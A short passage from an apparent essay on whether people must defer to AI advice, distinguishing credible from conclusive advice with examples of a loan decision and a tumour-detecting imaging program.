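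The assistant can advise the woman whose brother wants a loan by giving her considerations to assess for herself. *Credible LLMs* (2025), a set of slides from the University of Stuttgart, distinguishes trustworthy advice, which aims to provide potentially conclusive reasons for action, from credible advice, which aims to provide reasons relevant to a decision. It recommends that AI systems give credible advice, because people do not necessarily consult these systems to be told what is good for them. But even a conclusive reason would not give the woman a duty to obey the assistant. If the assistant helps her see from her brother's bank statements that he will gamble the money away, that may settle whether she should lend it, but the same fact would have settled it just as well if she had noticed the payments herself.

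People can still have a duty to take a machine's output seriously. If an imaging program regularly detects tumours that a hospital's radiologists miss, a doctor who never looks at its results may be negligent. She owes it to her patients to check them, but would no longer have that duty if the program became less reliable than the radiologists and stopped catching anything they missed.
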